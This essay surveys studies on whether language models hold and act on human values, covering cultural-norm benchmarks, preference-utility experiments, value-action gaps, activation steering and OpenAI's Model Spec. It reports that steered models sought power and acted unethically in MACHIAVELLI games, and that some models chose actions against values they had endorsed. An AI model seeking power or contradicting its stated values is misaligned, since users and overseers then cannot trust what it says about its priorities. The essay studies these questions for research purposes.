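A model can recognise that a text is about equality without determining what equality requires. Both members of the hiring panel would say their argument is about equality, so labelling both arguments correctly would not be enough to decide whether to support the proposal. To score how well a model applies a value, researchers have to decide whose application counts as correct.

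In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 9,261 scenarios based on descriptions of social customs in 75 countries. In one scenario, a colleague in Thailand has presented a plan that contains several errors. The relevant value is avoiding harm or offence to others, the documented norm is to avoid criticising people directly, and the matching advice is to point out the errors indirectly. The researchers varied how much of this background the models received. The table shows the percentage of each model's freely written advice that matched the documented norm.

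| Background given | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Value | 64.3 | 60.8 | 75.1 |
| Country and value | 75.9 | 77.8 | 88.8 |
| Country and correct norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

(The rows that mention a value cover only the 3,495 scenarios that had one. In those scenarios, the country alone gave 62.9, 69.4 and 77.4 per cent.)

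Telling a model which value mattered was often not enough for it to work out what to do. When the models only had to choose between two pieces of advice, however, they picked the right one 82 to 94 per cent of the time given the value alone. People also find it easier to recognise examples of a value than to think of them. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate how well a model would apply values when someone asks it for advice.

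When the request gave no background, the models' advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Adding "the United States" to a scenario also changed the models' activations less than adding any other country did, as if an American setting were already the default. So the models had learned other countries' examples of politeness or respect to some extent, but they used American or similar ones unless the request indicated another country.

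A national norm is a rough standard, since people in the same country often associate different examples with the same value. Advice that matches a website's description of Thailand could still seem wrong to many Thais, and a model that always gave it would be applying a stereotype. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this variation, but their scoring allows only one correct norm per scenario.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected individual judgments instead. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed value questionnaires and then said which values should come first in concrete situations, such as family disputes. Their questionnaire scores were only weakly related to these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. People also gave similar answers based on different values. For example,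 someone who advises a daughter to live near her parents may be thinking of duty or of who will look after the grandchildren.

This weak relationship counts against the idea that a model could work out what people want from a profile of their abstract values. It may be somewhat exaggerated, because Yao and colleagues deliberately selected questions on which different values favour different answers. Asking a model to play the part of a community's members isn't a good substitute for asking the members themselves. Telling models which culture to represent brought their answers closer to those of real people, but the simulated members varied less than the real ones and resembled some subgroups much more than others.

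Models can also fail to use examples they have learned. In the last row of the table from Arif and colleagues, the request named the country but misstated its norm, for instance saying that Thais generally criticise one another directly. All three models then did worse than with no background, failing even in many cases they had got right from the country alone. To test whether the false norm had erased the correct information or only overridden it, Arif and colleagues stopped the later parts of the model's processing from using the words that stated the norm. Llama's share of matching answers rose from 18 to 58 per cent, almost exactly its share when the request stated no norm. The correct information was still in the model, but it had little influence on the advice once the request contradicted it. Further training on examples with false norms raised the share to between 85 and 93 per cent,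 including for countries not in the training examples, but made the models slightly less likely to follow true norms.

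## Does a machine that represents human values act on them?

Llama gave bad advice about Thai customs even though it contained the right information, so finding a value inside a model doesn't show that the value guides the model's behaviour. A value that guides a person has a lasting effect on their choices, even when nobody has mentioned it. The equivalent in a language model would be priorities that stay the same across different questions and wordings, and that affect what the model does as well as what it says about itself.

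### Do models have priorities of their own?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such priorities in 23 models by having them choose between two outcomes at a time. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and the models could answer only A or B. The researchers presented pairs in both orders, so a model that always answered A would count as indifferent.

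They then gave each outcome a position μ on a scale of how much the model favours it, and a spread σ to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If x is at 1, y is at 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. When a model's choices have no order behind them, no set of positions will predict them well.

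The positions predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also made fewer circular choices, such as choosing x over y, y over z, and then z over x. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models' answers were circular less than 1 per cent of the time.

A model's answers might be consistent with one another and still have no influence on anything else it does. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that the ranking carries over to free answers, but fame could explain some of the match, because a model may both rank a painting first and name it because people write about it most.

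In a study by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this ratio by fitting a curve, a ln(N) + b, to how much the model favoured saving N lives in each country, rather than by asking it about the trade directly. The ratio can be large even if the preference is slight. For example, a could be only 0.1 for both countries, meaning that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's preferences. If the utility of every outcome also had a standard deviation of 1, a ratio of ten to one would mean that the model chose Japan about 56 per cent of the time when equal numbers were at stake.

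In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare 11 countries again, using two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose the neutral answer in every comparison.

A person who thinks two applicants are equally good will still name one if forced to, and might always name the one whose application is on top. That habit is weak evidence of how much they value either applicant, and GPT-4o's forced choices may be similar. But the neutral answer may only be a product of how the model was trained to respond to questions about human lives, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that asking directly might produce a denial of such a preference. Consistent tie-breaking also matters when a system has to choose, because if a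 hundred employers used the same model to decide between equally good applicants, the same group could lose every time.

Khan and colleagues also tested five models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an answer's number instead of its words, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. That difference is smaller than it sounds, because people in different countries often give similar average answers. Khan and colleagues also didn't test how much people's answers would shift under the same changes. Still, reversing the options doesn't change the question, so a model with a settled view shouldn't change its answer.

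Other shifts are weaker evidence that models lack values. In a hiring task, models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in opposing cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters significantly changed its ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. But people in Maio and Olson's experiments also changed their ratings of values after analysing their reasons, and this wasn't taken to mean that they had no values.

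If single answers are unreliable, averages over many answers may be more informative. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions, in 625 scenarios that varied factors such as economic pressure and social hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and compared them with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. The leading models mostly clustered together, and most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

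The scenarios shifted power, stimulation and hedonism most, and hardly changed universalism and benevolence. This is the best evidence here that models have something like stable priorities, at least about other people's welfare. When models reasoned before answering, economic pressure, social norms and hierarchy affected them 10 to 14 per cent less, but risk affected them 13 per cent more.

The comparison with people is less reliable. Power is among the top three values in Zhang and colleagues' average for humanity, whereas Schwartz's surveys put it last in most societies. Zhang and colleagues' way of converting survey answers into values may therefore measure something different from Schwartz's questionnaires. They also report that more than half of the models gave less varied answers than the people of any country, but this compares one model answering many times with a whole population,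 and one person answering many times would probably also vary less than their country does.

Zhang and colleagues also describe models as changing their answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. But they demonstrated this by having GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict which emoji went with a post, which has little to do with values. Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that some models repeated their ranking of 140 moral statements far more consistently than others.

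### When a model's choices contradict its stated values

Even a stable answer about values may not predict what a model chooses. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested this in seven models. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, and paired each of the 132 resulting settings with 56 of Schwartz's values. For each of these 7,392 pairings, they first asked a model how far it agreed with the value. In a separate task, they asked it to choose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. They used eight versions of each request and averaged the answers.

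| Model | Rejected the value but chose the action expressing it | Endorsed the value but chose the action against it | All mismatches | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,385 | 36 | 19.2% | .18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 729 | 415 | 15.5% | .56 |
| GPT-4o | 427 | 626 | 14.2% | .49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 203 | 903 | 15.0% | .41 |

Shen and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that models' stated values match their actions poorly, yet the mismatches amount to less than a fifth of the cases. The two figures differ because F1 here counts only cases in which the model rejected the value at least once:

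F1 = 2 × (rejected both times) / (2 × (rejected both times) + mismatches)

For GPT-4o-mini, a score of .56 with 1,144 mismatches implies that it rejected the value both times in about 740 cases. The roughly 5,500 cases in which it endorsed the value both times don't affect the score.

GPT-4o-mini's statements do predict its choices. If the two had been unrelated, about 29 per cent of the cases would have been mismatched, nearly twice the actual figure. But when its statement rejected a value, it still chose the action expressing that value about half the time. GPT-3.5-turbo did so about nine times out of ten, so its stated objections are almost useless for predicting its choices. In most of Claude Sonnet 4's mismatches, it endorsed a value and then chose an action against it.

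Some of these mismatches may be disagreements about what the value requires. In one case, about work in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose an action in which a manager makes decisions for the team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Someone can dislike dominating others and still think managers should set deadlines. Faulty examples could also account for some of the gap. A language model wrote the actions, and 27 people from the relevant cultures judged 88 per cent of a sample of 90 to be correct.

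People's values also predict their behaviour imperfectly, but researchers measure this differently in people than in models. In people, they usually test whether those who hold a value more strongly than others also act on it more. Shen and colleagues compared 56 values within each model, so their percentages can't be compared with a correlation of .30 or .62.

The causes probably differ too. A person who values equality may treat candidates unequally because she is tired, has fallen into a habit, or wants to avoid confronting a colleague. None of these applies to a model choosing between two sentences. It may contradict itself because a question about "social power" and a description of a manager at work resemble different kinds of training text. Choosing between sentences is also closer to answering a survey about hypothetical choices than to behaviour. Researchers could give people the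 same two tasks to see how much of the gap comes from the method, and give models real work to see whether the gap grows when they act.

### Changing a value inside a model

Researchers can do something with a model that they can't do with a person, which is to alter one internal quantity, leave everything else alone, and run the same situation again. Han and colleagues did this with their directions for Schwartz's values. At every word, they replaced the model's activations a with

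a* = a + αv

where v is the direction for a value and α is the strength of the change. In their main experiments α was 4, so they added the direction at four times its measured size. Stronger changes had larger effects but damaged the model's general knowledge, so they limited the loss to less than five points on a standard test.

The effect was smaller when the model wrote freely. On the English questionnaire, the 1.86-point rise was over a third of the possible range. When the model answered the same items in its own words and another model scored the answers from 0 to 10, the rise was 1.03 points, about a tenth of the range. The two scales aren't equivalent, but the difference suggests that a questionnaire can exaggerate how much a model has changed.

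Han and colleagues also tried the directions on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games used to measure how often a player seeks power or behaves unethically. Adding the power direction increased both behaviours, and adding the benevolence direction reduced both. The directions came from answers to users' questions, so their effect carried over to a quite different task. This is better evidence that represented values guide behaviour than any questionnaire provides. But a direction that changes behaviour at four times its usual size may have little influence at its usual size. One could test this by removing the direction from an otherwise unaltered model and checking whether its behaviour changes.

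Altering one value can also change others, and Abootorabi and colleagues found that with some methods these side effects followed Schwartz's circle. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025), however, maps which values change together in a particular model and compares that map with one based on Schwartz's theory. The model's own map predicted side effects better, though some values still changed unexpectedly. A developer who relied only on Schwartz's circle might therefore strengthen security in a model without noticing changes in other values.

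Mazeika and colleagues propose changing a model's whole set of preferences by training. They simulated a citizens' assembly, using profiles drawn from US census data, and trained a model to match the assembly's preferences. The model's political bias fell, even in scenarios outside the training. But simulated citizens are a doubtful substitute for real ones, since Yao and colleagues found that simulated members of a community varied less than the actual members.

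Zhang and colleagues classified ten values by the least demanding method that would shift them in a language model. A simple instruction was enough for six of the values in a small Llama model and seven in a small Qwen model. People can also answer a questionnaire as someone else if asked to, but a person who pretends to love power usually returns to their earlier priorities afterwards. It is less clear which of a model's many possible characters has the model's own priorities.

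### Values in writing

Developers also write down the values they want their models to follow. The best-known examples are Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

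The document describes what OpenAI wants, and its models may behave differently. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. A model could also recite the five values perfectly and still choose against them. The models in Shen and colleagues' study sometimes chose against values they had endorsed.

A written value still has to be applied to cases. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines care as considering the situation of everyone the model's work affects, following the norms of society and the profession involved, and producing dependable work. Suppose the hiring panel asks a model to rank forty applications. The ranking affects both the applicants the proposal would favour and those it would pass over. Recruiters' professional norms include both widening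 access and holding everyone to the same standard. Both panel members could therefore accept the whole definition and still expect opposite rankings.

The Spec also has rules about whose instructions take priority. These would help if the employer had already decided on a policy, but less so if the panel had asked for a "fair" ranking and its members meant different things by "fair".

Examples can narrow the range of interpretations, much as typical cases seemed to help people in Maio's experiments see where equality applied. But the examples have to include difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations support the same answer. A model can't learn from such an example what to do when those considerations conflict. Rejecting an applicant because of her race, for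 instance, is wrong on either panel member's view of equality, so that example wouldn't settle their dispute.

### Are human values too changeable to represent?

A more basic objection is that people's values may not be definite enough for a machine to represent. In a philosophical essay, *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that realistic models of human values should treat them as malleable, and distinguishes three kinds of change. A person can replace a value, as when they stop eating meat after reconsidering the moral status of animals. They can develop a new one, as when they come to value compassion while still valuing courage. They can also refine a value, as when they used to think honesty meant not saying false things and now think it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

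Ammann's main argument starts from the limits of the human mind. Nobody begins life with a complete picture of what they might encounter, so people sometimes face situations they have no view about. New contraceptives, for example, raised questions about sex, marriage and women's roles that earlier generations hadn't had to answer. To deal with a new situation, people have to form a new view, and Ammann considers that a change in their values.

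Ammann uses the example of a child who hates violence to argue that an adult's view need not have been there all along. The child may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a powerful state can keep violence down. If either could happen, depending on what the child experiences, then the early dislike of violence doesn't contain the adult's view.

Another reply is that only shallow values change. Someone who wants a yellow box because it contains chocolates will lose interest once the box is empty, but will still want chocolate. Ammann objects that any change in values can be explained this way. A new love of poetry can be described as a means to pleasure, but so can anything else a person comes to love, and "pleasure" then no longer predicts whether they will take up jazz.

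The psychology of values strengthens the argument. People often can't say why a value matters, a short essay can lower their rating of it, and their examples of it vary even within one country. So in many new cases, more information about what someone values wouldn't be enough for a machine, because there would be no settled answer to find. A system that people consult might also influence which answer they settle on.

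The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the 12-year Dutch surveys, which suggest that people's priorities are fairly stable. But importance ratings describe only the middle of Maio's three levels. The person who refined her idea of honesty might rate its importance 6 both before and after, even though she now applies it to a different set of cases. A machine that advises her has to identify those cases correctly.

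The best reply to Ammann is that values do change, but a machine can still represent them. Geographers can map a river delta and predict where its channels will go, even though it shifts every year. Similarly, a model of values could estimate the probability that a given person would make a given judgment in a particular situation, after particular experiences, rather than store a fixed list of values. For the child who hates violence, it would represent both adults the child might become, how likely each is, and what would lead to one or the other. It could also represent that a person has no settled view yet.

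Human values seem regular enough to make this worth attempting. Changes in one value tend to go with predictable changes in others, and lasting circumstances affect values more than brief ones. Some early work also tries to represent differences between people. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of Schwartz's values and adds the ones that match a chosen profile. This captures which values someone favours, but not how they apply those values or how the values might change. Current models also tend to understate human variety, so the reply applies only to what a model could represent.

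Even a perfect model of how values change would not determine which values to act on. Ammann's next essay discusses the idea that some changes in values are legitimate and others aren't, and predicting a change doesn't show which kind it is. Suppose a machine correctly predicts that the man on the hiring panel would support the proposal after a year of mentoring a young applicant, and would oppose it more firmly after a year of reading angry articles about quotas. The machine would still need a way to decide whether to follow his current view, follow one he might come to hold, or leave the decision to him.
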